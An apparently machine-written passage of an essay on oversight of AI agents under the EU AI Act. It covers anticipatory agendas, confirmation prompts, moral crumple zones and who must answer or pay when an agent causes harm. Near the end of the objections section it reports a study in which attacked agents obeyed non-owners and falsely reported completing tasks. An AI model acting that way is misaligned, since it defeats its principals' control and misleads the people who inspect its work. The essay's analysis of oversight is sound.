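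At the end of the first week, she might find this:

| Who asked for a meeting | Requests | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 14 |
| Collaborators | 25 | 5 |
| Journalists | 15 | 3 |

The agent declined 22 of 60 requests, or 37%, and that overall rate alone would not have worried her. But she learns that it declined 70% of students' requests and 20% of everyone else's. She also learns that it sent an unpublished manuscript to six collaborators. Each had asked for it, but she had not wanted it to circulate that widely. She already cared about how the agent treated students and how widely it shared the manuscript, but she had not written either concern down.

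She revises the agenda:

- **Purposes:** Supervising students now ranks equally with research time.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** The agent must keep Tuesday and Thursday afternoons free for students until the day before. It may no longer send out unpublished manuscripts without asking.
- **Considerations:** Short notice is not in itself a reason to decline a student.
- **Escalation triggers:** Ask before declining the same student twice in a row, and whenever a student's request clashes with a deadline from the funder.

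The new triggers reintroduce reactive oversight, but only at points she has chosen. From the second week, the agent has to consult her before a student loses a second meeting.

The first week is harder to defend. Fourteen students' requests had already failed before she looked at the table, so the first cycle catches an unforeseen harm no faster than any other review of totals. Frequent early inspections would limit the damage. In the benefits agency, an official who checked closures by postcode after three days could stop the closure of villagers' claims before anyone lost a payment.

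Inspection can also give other people a chance to object. Students might tell her that two afternoons are not enough, or that they clash with lectures. Baum and colleagues want people affected by an agent to be able to contest what it did, but they accept that access to records is of little use to someone with no recognised right to complain.

### What the system has to support, and how it can fail

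The cycle makes three demands on the technology:

- **Articulability.** The system must be able to hold the agenda as reasons with exceptions. Software that could store only "never decline a student" would lose the exception for the funder's deadline.
- **Inspectability.** A person must be able to compare the agent's actions, taken together, with the agenda. A million separate explanations would not meet this demand, even if every one were accurate, because nobody could read them.
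- **Modifiability.** Revisions must take effect reliably and in time. If she changes the rule about students on Friday, the agent should follow it on Monday, without anyone having to retrain the model.

Baum and colleagues then distinguish four failures, according to where in the cycle they arise. The examples apply them to the secretary agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
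| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or wrong for the job | The first version does not mention students |
| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software drops the exception for the funder's deadline |
| Compliance | The agent does not act on an agenda it has received correctly | The agent declines a student a second time without asking |
| Inspection | Nobody checks the record against the agenda, or the record is unreadable | She skips the weekly table |

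The distinctions are useful because each failure needs a different repair. For example, rewriting the agenda won't fix an agent that ignores it. But the visible result, a student who can't get a meeting, is the same in all four cases. To tell a translation failure from a compliance failure, someone would need a record of which version of the agenda the agent was using and how the system had represented it.

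### Does an agenda satisfy the AI Act?

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight. They match their three demands to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). Inspectability corresponds to understanding and monitoring the system (a). Articulability helps the overseer interpret its output correctly (c). Modifiability, together with the limits around the agent, helps the overseer override its output (d) and stop the system (e).

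The first match is convincing, because the "unexpected performance" that an agent's overseer has to detect may be visible only across many actions. The other matches are looser. A revised agenda changes what the agent does next week, but point (d) concerns the power to reverse an output in a particular situation, and that power comes from the triggers and technical limits. No demand corresponds to awareness of automation bias (b), although someone who reads the agent's tidy weekly table could easily trust it too much.

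The deployer would be mainly responsible for writing the agenda. Article 26 already requires deployers to assign competent overseers and follow the provider's instructions, and Baum and colleagues suggest that these duties could include setting and revising an agenda. The provider would still have to build a system that an agenda can govern, and might supply a default agenda.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more sceptical about both articles. They think Article 14(4) assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse it, which is often not feasible. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it. Returning to an earlier state works only if a safe one exists, and it cannot undo actions such as sending a letter. They also think Article 26 leaves a gap, because the provider must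 specify oversight measures but nothing clearly obliges the deployer to carry out complex ones. On that reading, an agency could buy an agent designed for weekly inspection and never inspect it.

An agenda could also change the agency's legal position. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as one. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent choosing tools from a documented list is not modified if the provider foresaw, tested and recorded that behaviour. By the same reasoning, a deployer would not become the provider by filling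 in an agenda within limits the provider has assessed.

The benefits agency faces a more obvious danger from another part of Article 25. A deployer also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. A manager who adds "decide the week's benefit claims" to the purposes of a general office agent may have made such a change.

### Confirmation before actions that cannot be undone

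Nannini and colleagues propose a more familiar safeguard, which is to let a person step in before the agent acts, for example through a confirmation prompt. They think this is necessary, and later review is not enough, when an action is irreversible and the provider's risk assessment finds that this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not claim that the Act requires approval of every action, because Article 14(4) requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

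They also say that while a person decides, the system should hold back only the actions that depend on the one awaiting confirmation, so that other work can continue. If the office agent proposes suspending a payment, it can go on requesting payslips for other claims, but it must not send the letter announcing the suspension.

How well this works depends on how many actions need confirmation. If 1% of the office agent's 30,000 daily actions need it, an official would see 300 prompts a day, which would take five hours at a minute each. If every outgoing letter counted as irreversible and the share rose to 10%, the prompts would take 50 hours. Even 300 prompts is worrying, given that Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands after their fiftieth prompt. The agency would do better to divide the prompts among several officials, or to withdraw the agent's power to suspend payments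 and have officials make those decisions.

Requiring confirmation would not have prevented the problem with the students either. Declining one meeting is neither grave nor irreversible, so the secretary agent would have had no reason to ask. Closing one villager's claim might not trigger a prompt either, if the agency can reopen it. An agency that uses agents for important work needs prompts for single actions that do serious damage, and an agenda with regular inspection to deal with harms that accumulate.

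### Objections to the proposal

An agency could publish a forty-page agenda of principles, hold a monthly inspection meeting and change nothing about what its agent does. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight structures can create an illusion of control, and Baum and colleagues admit that theirs could too. They reply that articulability, inspectability and the principal's duty to answer for harm even when the paperwork is complete make the illusion easier to detect, but they do not claim to prevent it. As in the earlier test of tracking, a regulator could change one entry in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. It could also plant a suspicious pattern in the records and see whether the inspectors find it.

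The work may be too much for the person in charge, who has to read the records regularly, notice what is missing and keep the agenda consistent as it grows. Baum and colleagues say that a deployment will fail if it demands this of someone without support, however good its technology is. They want better tools and protected time. But *Habituation at the Gate* suggests that time may not be enough, since experienced reviewers of agents' code became less thorough even though they were looking at finished work. Nobody has yet tested whether people who inspect agendas and weekly patterns stay alert for longer.

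The limits of the theory are a bigger problem for the benefits agency. Baum and colleagues' theory covers one person supervising one or more agents in a setting with identifiable norms. It excludes agents that negotiate with one another, oversight shared by several people, and principals that are institutions. The benefits agency is an institution, with six officials, a manager and a ministry above them, and so are most organisations that use high-risk systems. The officials might disagree about whether the agent should favour speed or leniency, and the theory does not determine who may change the agenda. An agency could make one person responsible for the agenda, but that person would be writing down compromises made by others.

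Baum and colleagues also doubt that present systems meet their demands. They cite a study from early 2026 in which researchers attacked working agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some falsely reported that they had finished a task. False reports are especially damaging because an inspector who relies on the agent's own account will find that everything conforms to the agenda. Other researchers found that language models judged neatly presented moral cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from a mass of irrelevant detail, of the kind an inbox contains. Newer models may do better on both counts, so anyone relying on these results would need to repeat the tests.

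### Wait, or never build them?

Baum and colleagues argue that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent must be anticipatory, and the available technology cannot support that, organisations are morally required to delay deployment until it can. It is unclear whether deploying the agent anyway would also break Article 14, because the article makes oversight measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

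Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the law. An agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. If the provider can't trace that drift, it can't show that the system still behaves as it did when assessed, and so can't meet the Act's requirements for a high-risk system. They wrote in April 2026, before legislators postponed those requirements, which would now apply to a benefits agent from December 2027 at the earliest.

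If officials without an agent take six weeks to decide a claim, applicants go without money in the meantime, and officials make mistakes too. This is a reason to try limiting the agent to narrower work, such as gathering documents, before giving up the agent.

*Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, compares systems at different levels of autonomy. It argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that the risks to safety are the most worrying. Better oversight would not answer the paper's objection to fully autonomous agents, because an agent that someone can effectively restrain is not fully autonomous.

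The automated check in Anthropic's experiment stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but this doesn't count against the 2025 paper, because the check is itself a restraint on the agent. In the version Anthropic described first, users could specify which actions to block, and the agent had to stop and hand over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The result is a good reason to stop asking people to approve every command, but not to give up the power to set an agent's limits. An agency that kept this power would not be using the kind of agent the paper opposes.

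## Who must answer when oversight fails?

When an AI agent does harm, two obvious people to blame are whoever set its limits and the official who approved the harmful action, even if that official had only 29 seconds to review it. Blaming the official suits everyone else, because the software company can point to the override button it supplied and the agency can point to the competent person it appointed to use it.

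### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to operators of automated systems. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, so that the technology still looks sound.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the aircraft lost its usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At very steep angles the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot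 could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. The official using the benefits tool could be in the same position. If the supplier assumes in its specification that a person checks every refusal, every wrong refusal is by definition the official's mistake.

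In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over a 2009 plane crash. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. Both companies said they would appeal.

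Operators are sometimes to blame, though. In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. Elish reports that the car's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

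In its final report in 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate supervision of its safety drivers as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

She could have braked, so treating her only as a crumple zone would be too generous. But Uber had given her a kind of job that people do badly in vigilance studies, and had removed a backup that might have compensated. It was reasonable to make her answer for the crash, but it is harder to defend making her the only one to answer for it in a criminal court.

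Elish also mentions the phrase *liability sponge* for operators who soak up responsibility in this way. An article in Harvard's *JOLT Digest* applies it to oversight laws. If a regulator requires a task that people can't reliably do, the article argues, merely running the system may breach the duty, and the overseer takes on the liability for the system's defects. The AI Act makes this less likely, because its oversight duties bind the provider and the deployer, not the individual official. But the agency could still dismiss the official, and a court could find them negligent under national law.

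Fink describes the same danger when she complains that officials are accountable without having real influence. According to Leiden University, she proposes defining the goals of oversight in advance and giving people tasks they can do well. In her view, people are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's outputs, but they can give an applicant a hearing.

### A gap or an abundance?

If we excuse the overseer, there may be nobody left to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create this kind of "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee, and neither the maker nor the operator can fully control or foresee what such a machine will do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it seems unfair to blame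 its programmer or the commander who sent it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the real problem is an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means *answerability*. Someone is answerable if others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify what they did, whether or not they deserve blame. Kiener also helped write the proposal for anticipatory oversight, so its use of his theory is not independent support for the theory.

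Kiener developed the theory in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who shrugged this off as bad luck would be behaving terribly. Kiener concludes that the child's parents can demand an account from him, which may be as short as saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. He owes them this even if they already know the facts, because it also assures them that he took their child's safety seriously.

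On Kiener's account, a person is *strictly morally answerable* for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. "Strict" is a legal term, and here it means the person need not have been at fault.

To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach today but can't, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Likewise, a driver who has failed to keep a child safe, even blamelessly, must still do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

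Applied to AI, the theory makes many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The car crashes only because the software makes this mistake while the car is on those tyres. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable, and would add any testers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed. He rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with each extra person leaving a smaller slice for the others.

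Kiener admits that this creates a problem. Nobody can make everyone answer, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary. One solution is for someone to declare that they will answer, so that others can fairly hold them to it. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023), which comes from outside the Baum and Kiener group, also defends having someone volunteer before any harm occurs. This could work well if the head of the benefits agency volunteered. But if the agency put the same promise into a junior official's contract, the official would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

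### Does a blameless person owe an answer?

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks the lorry driver has nothing to answer for. On his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a driver who looks back and finds nothing to change has not shown poor judgement. Baum and colleagues also describe his more specific objection that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. They had no such opportunity if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

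Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. A driver who has the brakes checked and slows down near a school is already responding to the reasons against hitting a child. So he had an opportunity to act on those reasons, even if he had none in the second before the accident.

Kiener's reply answers the point about opportunity, but it doesn't show why the driver must answer for the death itself. Suppose two drivers take the same precautions and only one hits a child. Both had the same opportunity beforehand, so opportunity can't explain why only one of them owes the parents an account. The difference is that one caused a death, and the case for giving that fact so much weight relies on the sense that walking away would be disrespectful. Shoemaker could agree that walking away would be disrespectful, but call the driver's duty common decency instead of responsibility. That dispute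 is unresolved, but it matters little to an applicant who wants to know why her payments stopped, so Kiener's reply is good enough for deciding who must explain a failure.

The theory has a more serious weakness when it is applied to overseers. Baum and colleagues infer that anyone with an obligation to guard against a harm also has an opportunity to take precautions against it. The benefits official with 1,000 applications a day has the obligation on paper but can't extend the review time, change the tool or turn cases away. Kiener could reply that an obligation nobody could fulfil is not a real one. The official would then not be strictly answerable for most of the errors they missed, but the manager who set the caseload would be. This result is sensible, and it would make the theory a defence against crumple zones. But it depends on investigators establishing what the official was able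 to do before they consider the duties the official signed up to.

The theory also barely covers the most common way overseers fail, which is by doing nothing. In a footnote, Kiener sets aside responsibility for omissions. In another of his examples, Dan is supposed to monitor a self-driving car and intervene if necessary, but his choice of settings makes him answerable, not a failure to intervene. An official who must approve each refusal contributes to a wrong one by approving it. If refusals go out at five o'clock unless the official stops them, a wrong one goes out because the official did nothing. An agency should not be able to free its officials from having to answer by switching from approvals to a deadline. The natural fix is to count a failure to do what one's role requires as a contribution to the harm.

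### Three explanations for one closed claim

Suppose the agency's office agent closes a woman's claim while she is still entitled to benefit, and she falls behind with her rent before anyone notices the mistake. Baum and colleagues distinguish three situations that bear on who must answer to her.

| What happened | Who must answer | What they might say |
|---|---|---|
| The agency required two letters and a phone call before any closure, and inspected closures every week. The post lost both letters, and her phone had been stolen. | The agency | It took proper care, and can show how. |
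| The agency let the agent close claims after seven days, although post to her village takes four days each way. Or nobody carried out the weekly inspection. | The agency, and within it whoever wrote the instructions, skipped the inspection or left no time for it | They may have an excuse. If not, they deserve blame. |
| The agency's instructions were sound, but the agent closed the claim without making the required call, although the provider had promised that it would follow such instructions. | The provider | It has to explain why the system did not do what it promised. |

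In the second situation, a *justification* would deny that anyone did wrong. The agency might argue that seven days was a reasonable limit, but that would be hard to defend here. An *excuse* admits the mistake but gives a reason not to blame the person who made it. Whoever wrote the instructions might show that the postal service had slowed its deliveries that week without telling anyone.

The third situation is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because Baum and colleagues accept that the principal and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same harm. They leave open in what order people should demand answers from the two. The obvious choice is for the woman to start with the agency, because it chose the system and holds her file, and she may not know who the provider is. The agency can then demand an explanation from the provider.

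Baum and colleagues' theory does not cover institutions, so someone inside the agency has to decide who gives her that answer. If nobody decides, the job will probably fall to the official whose name is on the letter.

### Who has to pay?

Even with an explanation, the woman still needs money for her rent. Baum and colleagues leave open who owes compensation. Kiener distinguishes his theory from *strict liability*, the legal rule that makes someone pay or face punishment however careful they were. Under his theory, a strictly answerable person can avoid blame and liability by showing that they took care.

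The Air France case shows that payment, fault and guilt can be decided separately. Air France paid families €17,500 per victim in 2009, according to DW. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that in 2023 a lower court found both companies imprudent but acquitted them because it saw no indisputable causal link with the crash. They were convicted three years later.

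When an HR professional supervises software that harms someone, it may be unclear whether the developer, the company that bought the software or the professional has to pay. Botero Arcila (2023) raised this question in *AI Liability in Europe*, while the EU was still working on new liability rules for AI. One proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of proving that AI caused harm. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) finds no successor under discussion. Negligence claims therefore still depend on national law. The person harmed usually has to prove that someone was careless and that this caused the loss, which is hard without access to the system.

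The EU does have a revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that apply to providers of AI agents. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for death, injury and some damage to property or data if a defect in their product caused it, even if they were not careless. A patient injured by a defective scan-reading tool could therefore claim against its manufacturer. But one missed bleed would not prove a defect, because the test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

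The directive would not help the woman whose claim the agent closed, because it does not cover purely financial loss. She may do better under the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, such as an unlawful automated decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* stresses that the organisation remains accountable for its use of personal data even if a reviewer approved the output. It treats a reviewer's hasty approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed. But it adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

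Her chances therefore depend on what went wrong. If the agency was careless, she might win a negligence claim under national law. If the AI agent did not follow sound instructions, the agency might recover money from the provider under their contract, but she is not a party to that contract. If everyone took proper care, she may get her benefit back but no compensation for the consequences of losing it.

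The law could help her by requiring the agency to prove that it took care, instead of requiring her to prove that it did not. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on criminal-law rules that reverse the burden of proof in this way. She would still get nothing extra if the agency had been careful. A stricter law could make the agency pay for the consequences of every wrongful closure, and leave it to recover the money from the provider when the system was at fault. She would not have to find out which of the three explanations was true, and the agency would have a financial reason to give its officials more than 29 seconds.
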